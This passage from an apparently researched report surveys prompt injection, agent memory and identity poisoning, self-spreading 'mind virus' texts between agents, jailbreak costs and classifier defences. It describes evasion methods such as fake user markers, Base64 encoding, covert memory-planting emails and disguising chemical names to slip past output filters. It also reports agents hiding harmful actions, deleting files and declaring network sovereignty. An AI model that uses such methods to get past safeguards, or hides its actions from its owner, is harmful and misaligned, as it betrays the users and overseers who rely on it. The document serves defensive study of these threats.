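The other character, Sydney, already existed. Sydney was Bing Chat's internal codename, which a student, Kevin Liu, discovered by getting the chatbot to reveal its initial instructions. Soon after its launch, the chatbot gave such unsettling replies that Microsoft limited how long people could talk to it. Cristiano Giardina then made a website, "Bring Sydney Back", whose hidden text revived the persona. A post on 1 May 2023 invited people to open the site in Edge and talk to Sydney in the sidebar. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could be a security nightmare waiting to happen*, Giardina wanted to raise awareness of indirect prompt injection.

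Visitors who followed that invitation knew what they would get, so Giardina's site is weak evidence about deception. It does show that a stranger's web page could bring back a character the developer had tried to restrain. Neither case has a reported success rate. Greshake and colleagues thought success was too hard to measure in open-ended conversations, but reported that their prompts often worked on the first attempt.

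### What a character adds to a command

An injected command can be much simpler. The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity* reports that in March 2023 Mark Riedl hid a line on a web page telling Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Bing did so. That command is finished once the model has obeyed it, whereas the pirate had a reason to steer every later reply towards finding out the user's name.

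An attacker who uses a character may not need to predict how the conversation will go. In one session, Greshake and colleagues used a prompt to instruct Bing to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but did not specify how. A researcher posing as a journalist asked about the weather. Bing then asked about his plans for the next day, his work and whether he wrote under a pen name. After learning his name, it offered him a link to a secret community of people who shared his interests, along with an access code supposedly made from his name.

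Greshake and colleagues did not test the goal and the character separately, so the goal may have mattered more here. Some of their other attacks also led Bing to improvise. In one, they prompted it to avoid answers from *The New York Times*, and it claimed that the newspaper had lost its credibility and cited an unrelated article as evidence. Their account of that attack mentions no persona, so a command alone may be enough to produce new behavior over several turns.

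A planted description of a person can also affect a model's answers on subjects the attacker never mentions. Greshake and colleagues injected biographies of conservative or liberal users and told Bing to agree with the user, without naming any political issue. Bing's answers on various issues then leaned toward the user's politics, often throughout the session. The planted persona here described the user. Ghandeharioun and colleagues similarly found that a model's picture of its user affects what it will do.

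The pirate also had a cover story that explained why Bing was behaving strangely. But agents can hide an attack without a new character. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public contest in which the agent usually had to take a harmful action and conceal it in its reply to the user. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its reply also concealed it about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5.

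An attacker can shape an agent's conduct over time without giving it a personality. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an outsider who could edit a working agent's "constitution" added "holidays" on which the agent was supposed to behave in particular ways. The agent tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a chat server and sent unauthorised emails. The holidays seemed less suspicious than explicit rules. This is one case without a comparison group, but it suggests that planted customs can influence an agent's behaviour in some of the ways a character can. Attackers can make such changes last longer by altering an agent's memory or identity file.

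Some attacks work without changing the Assistant's ordinary character. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes an attacker who kept revising an email to an assistant that managed someone's inbox. The seventh version supplied the exact words of a reply confirming that the owner would moderate a conference panel, and described sending it as just the kind of thing an assistant should handle. The agent sent the reply. Because it was still acting as a helpful assistant, a defence such as activation capping, which holds a model near that character, would probably not have stopped the attack.

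### Comparisons on tool-using agents

No published experiment appears to give some agents a full character and others a plain command with the same aim, then follow both through a long task. The closest is a test of wording in which Rashidi injected the same harmful command, phrased in four ways, into each of 20 office tasks. The agent was GPT-4o-mini, and an attack counted as successful if the attacker's address, file or other target appeared in an action the agent took.

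| Wording of the command | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| The agent has entered a new mode ("persona") | 15 |
| The command comes from an authority | 12 |
| Obeying would help the user | 11 |
| Plain instruction | 5 |

The "persona" wording told the agent that it was now in "data relay mode", which is barely a character because it has no traits and no aim beyond the single command. Rashidi compared each wording only with the claim of authority and found no statistically significant difference. The same test on the "persona" wording and the plain instruction gives a p-value of about 0.004, so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the "persona" wording also insisted that the agent act before answering the user, while the plain version only asked it to use another tool as well, and this insistence could explain the gap.

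But forceful wording does not always help. In *Decision Hijacking* (2026), adding an order to ignore all previous instructions made attacks less likely to succeed on average. Models also differ greatly in how they respond. Rashidi tried the claim of authority on Claude Haiku 4.5, which never obeyed it. In 9 of the 20 trials with the command in the first tool's result, Haiku used no tools, so it never saw the command. In the other 11, it used at least one tool and did not obey.

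The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed is much larger, with 464 participants and about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They used language models to identify 27 strategies and label each attempt with the ones it used, about four on average. Attempts that told the agent it was someone else succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% for openly overriding the rules, 3.7% for presenting the task as a game or fiction, and 4.3% for the best strategy, inserting fake reasoning for the model to continue. Participants chose and mixed their own strategies, so these small differences are weak evidence about cause, but there is no sign in them that a new identity has a large advantage.

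The most widely applicable attack used a fictional setting. One participant wrote a template that presented the whole interaction as a simulation with a control panel. With minor changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Neither study could detect the main advantages a character might have, because both counted a specific action during a short task. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) warns that earlier context can change how an agent works even when it appears to complete its task as usual. A fair comparison would therefore have to examine everything the agent did, including in situations the injected text did not cover.

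### Recent success rates

Most published rates cover injections of every kind, not just planted characters.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple version of the problem. Web agents worked on copies of sites such as Gmail and Amazon, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 25% of runs on average. Buttons were over three times as effective as links, and mentioning the user's task in the injected text raised the success rate by up to nearly six times.

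The other rates in the table come from the contest and from tests of Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested in a coding environment and as an agent operating a graphical interface. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026.

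| Test and source | Model | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest, Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Each counted separately | 0.5% |
| Public contest, Dziemian and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Each counted separately | 8.5% |
| Web agents, Korgul and colleagues | GPT-5 | 1 | 13% |
| Web agents, Korgul and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 43% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
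| Graphical interface, no safeguards, VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards, VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 57.1% |
| Coding, no safeguards, VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% |
| Gray Swan test, The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan test, The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |

Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if the attempts were independent. With a 4.7% chance of success per attack on Opus 4.5, 100 independent attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, but the measured rate was 63%. Some scenarios must be much harder to break than others, and repeating attacks on the harder ones achieves little. In the public contest, participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios.

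Opus 5 also resisted every attack in a set of 129 browser scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The sample is not random, and attackers will look for whatever the test left out. The result is still a large improvement, and Anthropic reports that the biggest gains over Opus 4.8 on its agent safety tests were in resistance to injection.

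It is hard to say how other companies' models compare. According to VentureBeat, the safety document for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

The contest rates do not measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, which makes an attack easier. The organisers also asked for extra filters to be switched off. However, an attacker can place one successful text where many agents will read it.

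An earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), suggests that third parties can succeed more often than users. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The two groups of attacks may have differed in other ways, because participants chose how to attack and some kinds of violation were more common in one group.

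### Defences and their limits

Developers can train models to prioritise trusted instructions, so that a system prompt outranks a user's request and a web page has no authority. This can help, but it depends on the model recognising where text came from. Many contest participants inserted fake markers to make their text look like a new message from the user, which was among the more successful strategies against both Claude and GPT models.

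The contest included SecAlign-70B, a Meta model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks per scenario for each model. They kept 217 against SecAlign, so it must have failed in at least 25 scenarios.

Developers also add safeguards such as filters around the model. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% with Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the company's earlier safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Such results can become outdated once attackers adapt. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily bypass defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

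Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a model used to filter instructions out of incoming text might obey a disguised instruction if it is capable enough to recognise it, while a simpler model might miss the instruction. They got an injection past Bing's defences by encoding it in Base64.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training is not enough and call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. For example, a program could decide the steps of a task from the user's request alone, and a separate model could then read a web page and fill in a few missing details. A character planted in the second model could lie about the page, but it couldn't add a step that sends an email. This design is less flexible, because the program can't plan ahead when the next step depends on what the page contains.

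Such a design can also carry out the right steps with the wrong information. *MetaPI* (2026) describes an attack that presented the attacker's address as a new delivery location approved by the platform. An agent that has to look up the address may send the goods there without taking any unplanned action. To prevent this, the system has to check whether each source has the authority to change the information it supplies. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

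## Characters that persist in agents' files and spread

The pirate character that Greshake and his colleagues induced in Bing lasted only until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page. Most characters induced through text end this way, because a new session starts without the injected text. An attacker who wants the character back has to inject the text again.

Personal agents that keep files about themselves have weakened this limit. OpenClaw, the most widely deployed of them in early 2026, runs on its owner's computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram, and can use the owner's email, payment services and files. At the start of each session, its software loads several text files into the model's context. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality and values. Others describe the owner, set rules of conduct and record what the agent has learned.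 The agent adapts to its owner by editing these files as it works.

If an attacker adds a sentence to one of these files, the model receives it along with the owner's settings and has less reason to treat it as untrusted than if it came from a stranger's web page.

### Poisoning a live agent

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's stored state into capability, identity and knowledge. Capability consists of skills, which are add-ons containing written instructions and sometimes scripts. Identity covers the agent's persona, values and rules, and its owner's profile. Knowledge is the agent's long-term memory.

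They attacked each part separately on a working OpenClaw installation connected to Gmail and to the payment service Stripe, which they ran in test mode. Of their 12 scenarios, six leaked private data, such as a passport scan or psychiatric notes. The other six did something hard to undo, such as refunding all recent payments or permanently deleting emails.

Each attack had two phases. In the first, a prompt got the agent to write false material into its files, or the researchers installed a tainted skill. In the second, usually in a new session, an ordinary-sounding request set off the harmful action. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation, and they averaged the results over five runs.

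| Model | No poisoning | Identity | Knowledge | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 85.4% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 75.4% | 83.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 63.1% | 80.8% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 33.1% | 44.2% | 55.4% |
| Average | 24.6% | 64.3% | 74.4% | 68.3% |

Identity attacks had the lowest average success rate, partly because the models accepted changes to identity files less often than changes to memory. Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of the identity changes and GPT-5.4 accepted 96%. When the researchers planted the false identity material themselves, the harmful action followed in 61% to 93% of cases, depending on the model.

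These figures are weak evidence of how easily a stranger could get the material in. The test program sent its prompts through Telegram, apparently the same channel the owner would use, and Wang and colleagues say they studied what happens after an injection succeeds. They also tested only one platform and wrote all the scenarios by hand.

### False trust instead of a villain

The attacks on identity files often did something other than turn the agent into a villain, so the 64.3% should not be read as the success rate for doing that. In an example that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the attacker adds a web address to the owner's profile and labels it as the owner's backup location. When the owner later asks the agent to copy some settings to the backup location, the agent uploads the owner's passwords and access keys to the attacker. The agent still treats the upload as sensitive,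 but it believes the owner has approved the destination.

Wang and colleagues summarise identity poisoning as a change in whom the agent trusts. The agent in the example is still acting as a helpful assistant with the same personality and aims, but it has a false belief about its owner, so activation capping would probably not prevent the leak. The false entry is also hard to spot. An owner can check an invented history of refunds against payment records, but no record shows which backup service the owner prefers.

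Some of the capability attacks didn't depend on the model's character or beliefs. A skill can include a script that the computer runs without the model reading it. Malicious instructions in a skill's documentation succeeded only 3.3% of the time against Opus 4.6, but it ran the harmful scripts every time.

Wang and colleagues tried several defences on Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable model. Adding safety principles to the agent's rules lowered the success rate of identity attacks from 85.4% to 49.2%. A security skill that made the agent go through a checklist before acting lowered it to 9.2%, although capability attacks still succeeded 63.8% of the time.

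They also tested file protection, which instructed all four models to be careful about changing identity and memory files and to wait for the owner's approval. According to the abstract, this blocked 97% of malicious changes. In the detailed results, the average share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, a reduction of 94%. None got through with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4, but 16.8% did with Sonnet 4.5. The agents made all legitimate changes without the instruction, but only between 0.5% and 13.2% of them with it, depending on the model.

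The loss might be smaller in practice, since an owner could approve the changes the agent holds back. But this approval step would protect the owner only if they read each request carefully, and a false backup address looks much like a real one.

### Poisoning memory with a single email

An outsider usually can't message an agent on Telegram, but anyone can email its owner. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; not the team that evolved persona prompts) tested whether one email could plant a false memory in an agent. The attacker never sees how the agent responds and gets no second attempt.

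The attack counted as an end-to-end success only if the agent saved the false memory, gave no sign of this in its visible reply, and the memory affected its behaviour in a later session. The researchers mixed the attacker's email with harmless ones in a real mail system. The agent read the inbox either in the background on a schedule or when the user asked it to.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to write the emails, testing them against an imitation agent that they ran themselves. The training rewarded emails that got this agent to save the false memory without mentioning it. An email earned full credit if the memory went into a file that the agent loads every session, and a fifth as much if it went into storage that the agent has to search. The trained model could then write an email for a new false memory in one attempt.

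In background runs on 56 cases held back from training, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time on an agent the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and ran on Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how much the user's involvement affected the success rate.

| Agent and model | In the background | User asks for a summary of emails | User also asks what the agent did |
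|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |

When the user asked what it had done, GPT-5.4 still saved the false memory 67.9% of the time, so the last column is less reassuring than it looks. Its reply usually revealed the attack, though, which gave the user a chance to find and delete the memory.

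These results depended on the training. Five kinds of hand-written email, all telling the agent to save something silently, never succeeded end to end against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. The trained model's emails also worked on two other agent systems and got past several defences. One filter that checks incoming text for injections missed 92% of them.

However, Zhang and colleagues chose their cases in a way that favours the attack. They began with 200 false memories, inserted each one directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour as intended. The 87.5% therefore applies to memories already known to work on that model once saved. They also assumed the email had reached the inbox, so they didn't test spam filters, and they didn't check whether the memories would survive weeks of ordinary use.

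The planted memories were false facts and preferences, not characters. An attacker might use the same method to add a persona description to a file that the agent loads every session. The description would probably be longer and stranger than a false preference, which could make the agent less likely to save it or more likely to mention it. Zhang and colleagues' success rates don't measure either effect.

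### Texts that agents pass on

Text that gets an agent to save it could also get the agent to send it to other agents. Lee and Tiwari (2024) described "Prompt Infection", in which a malicious prompt copies itself between connected agents like a computer virus. *AgentWorm* (2026) extends the idea to OpenClaw-type agents. It argues that earlier such attacks died out after one step because nothing kept the text in the agent's context, whereas an agent with stored files can stay infected and infect others.

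*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, is the most detailed study of how such texts spread through ordinary conversation. The researchers define a mind virus as an idea or goal that causes the agents that adopt it to pass it on. To create one, they had the language model Kimi K2.5 write candidate texts, measured how well each one spread, and had the model revise the best ones over several rounds. They used Kimi because Claude models refused to write the texts.

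In Papadopoulos and colleagues' first experiment, six agents worked together on a programming project. One of them had a mind virus in its system prompt and could only message the others. Some of the mind viruses promoted harmless causes such as whale welfare, and others promoted the supremacy of AI over humans or of one country over the rest. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the cause at the end.

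The harmless causes spread in nearly all the models tested. AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one run, Gemini agents abandoned their programming, declared their network sovereign and wrote scripts to keep their manifesto in place. One took on a planted character with its own aims and manner of speaking, describing itself in its memory file as a "Guardian of the Network". Seriously harmful acts were rare. The agents went as far as sending a command to the cloud service that hosted them in only one of 20 trials.

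### How far a text can travel

The second experiment tested whether a text could persist without constant reinforcement. Two agents talked for up to ten turns each, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in their files. Each infected agent then met agents that had never seen the text. For this setting, Papadopoulos and colleagues also produced texts that told agents to take specific actions, such as creating a file advertising a cryptocurrency, deleting a user's files or installing unknown software.

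The text spread most effectively when agents saved it in their identity file, SOUL.md. About 88% of the infected agents did this, and they infected 55% of the agents they met. Those that saved it elsewhere infected only 17%, mostly because they didn't try. The text was no longer in their system prompt when they restarted, so they often overlooked or ignored it. Some of the gap could also reflect how persuaded the agents were, since they chose where to save the text.

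These rates determine whether an outbreak grows. If each infected agent meets k others and infects each with probability p, it produces kp new infections on average, so the number of infected agents grows when

kp > 1, or k > 1/p.

At 55%, an infected agent has to meet only two others for the outbreak to grow. At 17%, it has to meet six.

A text could keep spreading while its content changed. One began as a call for AI rights and ended as a vague promise to treat the next agent as real. Another began by asserting American dominance, but later agents talked about their dependence on the Linux operating system. The agents paraphrased the messages and mixed them with their existing instructions to be helpful. The texts that kept their meaning best usually included an instruction to copy them word for word. It is therefore harder for an attacker to spread a particular character than to spread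 just any text.

Resistance varied a lot between models, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Sonnet 4.6 never spread the texts that called for specific actions. Even when the researchers put one in its own identity file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the first experiment, was about as susceptible to the action texts as the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

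Agents with an empty identity file were easier to infect, while those with a task often worked on it instead of passing the text on. Giving an agent a definite personality did not protect it. One that had been playing a pirate throughout readily installed the unknown software and saved the instructions in pirate dialect.

### Whether the character helps the text spread

Many of the texts shared a strange style, even when they promoted different causes. They described agents as nodes in a network, referred to resonance and echoes, and urged the reader to preserve something through memory loss. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this a "viral persona".

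The style mainly reflects what language models associate with self-spreading texts, rather than evolution toward what helps a text spread. Most of it was there from the start. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 99% of the successful texts and 96% of Kimi's untested drafts, and talk of resonance appeared in 22% and 29%, respectively. Other models also tended to write this way when asked for a self-spreading text.

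These themes seem to help the texts spread somewhat. Rewriting the texts without them generally made the texts spread less, especially the harmful ones, although a few still spread well. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found a direction for the style in the activations of two open models. It resembled the directions for characters such as an oracle, and in Qwen it was among the directions least similar to the one for an assistant. Steering the models along it made them contact other agents more often. But the texts used to find the direction may also have contained stronger appeals to spread the message, and those appeals, rather than the persona, could explain the result.

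The texts that called for specific actions relied less on giving agents new values. The file-deletion text described agents as tidying a shared computer after its previous user. An agent that believed this could destroy someone's files and recommend that others do the same while still acting as a helpful assistant.

### A defence that works for now

A short warning stopped the action texts from spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the identity file saying that some agents carry mind viruses, and that an agent should refuse any request that asks it both to do something and to pass the request on. They then tried for 15 rounds to evolve texts that would get past the warning on Haiku 4.5. None of the more than 150 candidates spread beyond the first new agent. In many cases, the agent with the warning persuaded the infected one to clean up its file.

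The warning works because every successful text the researchers could produce contained an explicit request to pass it on. The warning might fail against an influence without such a request. *Thought Virus* describes such an influence, in which text with no apparent connection to a concept biases an agent towards that concept. One biased agent spread the bias through a network of six agents, and the bias weakened along the way but did not disappear.

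Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat. An attacker who controls one agent in a programming team can often reach the whole computer anyway, and someone who wants to influence a social network can flood it with posts. They expect the danger to grow if companies use many specialised agents, because an outsider might be able to reach the most powerful ones only through other agents. An established outbreak would also be hard to clear, since any infected agent the company missed could reinfect the rest.

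### Attempts outside the laboratory

All the success rates above come from tests that researchers ran on their own systems. To look for real cases, Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, up to 18 March 2026. After removing one large spam campaign, they had about 700,000 posts. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these to roughly 2,000 apparent attempts to start a mind virus, by about 400 accounts.

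Papadopoulos and colleagues found no clear case of a text spreading from agent to agent, though people or their agents had tried to make this happen. In the most prominent attempt, a post asked agents to advertise a forum and to save that instruction in their memory. Seven accounts that posted at almost exactly the same times produced most of the traffic, and when they stopped, the other posts soon stopped too. Some agents obeyed the request, but there was no sign that they recruited others.

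A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closer. Its posts contained an installation command for agents to run, which replaced their identity and memory files with the religion's own versions. Activity continued for a while after the main account slowed down, but other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts containing the command. Some of the interest probably came from human owners who had heard about the religion online.

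This search could have missed many cases because it relied on fairly explicit wording and covered only public posts on one network. It would not have found an agent that rewrote its identity file and never posted about it.

The Moltbook results agree with a laboratory test on a copy of such a network, in which researchers could not evolve any text that spread through posts alone. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and their reposts diluted the text. One version spread moderately well among Gemini 3 Flash agents, but it did so by getting them to run a script that overwrote the identity file.

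Security firms have also found malicious skills outside the laboratory, on ClawHub, the marketplace where OpenClaw users get add-ons. Wang and colleagues cite reports from Snyk and from Koi Security, which alone counted 341. An attacker who gets a harmful script installed this way doesn't have to persuade the model to adopt a different character.

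## How well current models and their filters resist

In 2026, getting a model to play a criminal chemist is much harder than it was for the people who wrote the DAN jailbreak prompt, provided the developer has invested in guarding that subject. But on some leading models, finding an attack that draws on published tricks still costs less than $300.

### The same attacks on four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the best like-for-like comparison. The researchers, who work with the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, ran their tests in July 2026. They began with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some techniques present the harmful request in another form, such as a fictitious technical book with gaps for the model to fill in. Others support the request, for example by setting up a persona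 in the system prompt or inventing earlier answers in which the model complied.

Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of these techniques and 500 that experts put together. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. The table gives their estimates of what an attacker with their tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

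| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok at only $24 in the cyber domain. A developer can also fix one domain and leave the others vulnerable. The experts' combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains.

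These counts are for whole combinations, so they don't show how much a persona contributed. Recent tests that treat role-play as a separate method are small. In *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models*, Perel (2025) made 320 attempts of four kinds on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 80 of them used role-play. About 36% of all the attempts worked, but plain requests almost never did. Both models are now well behind the leading ones.

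The zeros for Claude and GPT don't rule out universal jailbreaks. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. Even if the 1,000 random ones were a fair sample, up to about 0.3% of the total, or about 300,000, could be universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique of this kind that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

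Experts with more freedom have jailbroken the GPT models. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version. The security company Penligent writes that, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing before launch, and OpenAI blocked the specific attacks. FAR.AI's result therefore shows that these models resist a large set of fixed attacks, which is easier than resisting a skilled person who keeps trying.

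### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures resistance by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The institute found one for every system it tested. Finding it took ten minutes for one leading system, because a publicly known attack still worked. For another, released six months later, it took over seven hours and required a new attack.

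That comparison covers only two systems and only biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about such tests, says that breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Someone who wants a character to help with an unguarded subject may therefore face little more resistance than before.

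More capable models aren't reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public contest, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into defences.

Developers' reports suggest that models are getting better at resisting misuse, but they rarely give separate results for misuse that involves characters. Anthropic reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model cooperated with misuse less than any other model the company tested in an automated audit. Safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, further improved how the model handled harmful requests. Customers who use the model through Anthropic's API without a system prompt don't get that extra protection.

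A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to "prefill", in which someone else writes the start of the model's answer. Both weaknesses matter here because people usually define a character in the system prompt, and DAN prompts relied on a forced opening to keep the model in character.

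### Judging the text instead of the speaker

When a developer relies on refusal training alone, the same model plays the character and decides whether to refuse. The persona can influence that decision, as the joker and poet personas evolved by Zhang and colleagues did. A developer can instead use a separate classifier to check the conversation and block harmful content.

A refusal may be out of character for DAN, but the classifier only estimates whether a text is harmful and doesn't have to continue the dialogue as DAN. Instructions for purifying a restricted chemical also contain much the same information whether the Assistant or a fictional villain gives them.

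An attacker who faces such a filter has to get the model to comply and also disguise the content. A character could still help, for example one that speaks in riddles, but the answer must remain clear enough for the attacker to use.

Another option is to rewrite the request before the main model reads it. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) put 200 harmful requests into emotional tones such as fear and curiosity, which raised GPT-4o mini's rate of unsafe answers from 9% to 28%. When GPT-4.1 first rewrote the requests in a neutral tone, the rate fell to 11.5%. The study did not test personas. Rewriting might remove a persona in the same way, but it would also spoil legitimate role-play.

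### Constitutional classifiers

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). They are based on a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the rules block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and allow high-school chemistry. A model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each category. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, wrap them in known jailbreaks and generate new attacks. They then train the classifiers, which are themselves language models, on the results, along with harmless text to limit wrongful refusals.

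One classifier reads the user's input. Another reads the answer as the main model writes it and estimates, after each token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They knew how the system was built, and their attempts included DAN prompts and role-playing scenarios.

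None of the participants' 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. The most successful participant got six answers in full detail across all their reports. The best reports mostly rephrased questions to look innocent or drew out very long answers that earned marks from the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

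Partial success helps an attacker less when a project has many steps. If someone has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that the filter could greatly reduce the help a novice gets. But real steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker can look elsewhere for missing answers.

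Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to measure what each part of the system contributed. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on the ordinary trained model. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% is low, probably because participants had altered their questions so much to get past the filter that even a model without safety training often didn't give the harmful answer.

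The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of traffic on claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that filtered chemical weapons content and needed less computation, and tested it with automated attacks that differed from those in its training. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. They raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. This version was practical to use, but the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype.

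### Later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that people could break filters of this older design. Some attackers scattered a request through computer code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to chemicals by harmless names, such as food flavourings, so that the output classifier didn't recognise them. Four attacks got answers to all the target questions in at least half the usual detail, and took an average of 27 hours to find.

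Such disguises can make the model less useful. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one disguise and to 49% under another. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save computation, they later added a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the main model's own activations. The probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score for that traffic is

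0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The table compares four designs. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| Design | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computation, relative to the first design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
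| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
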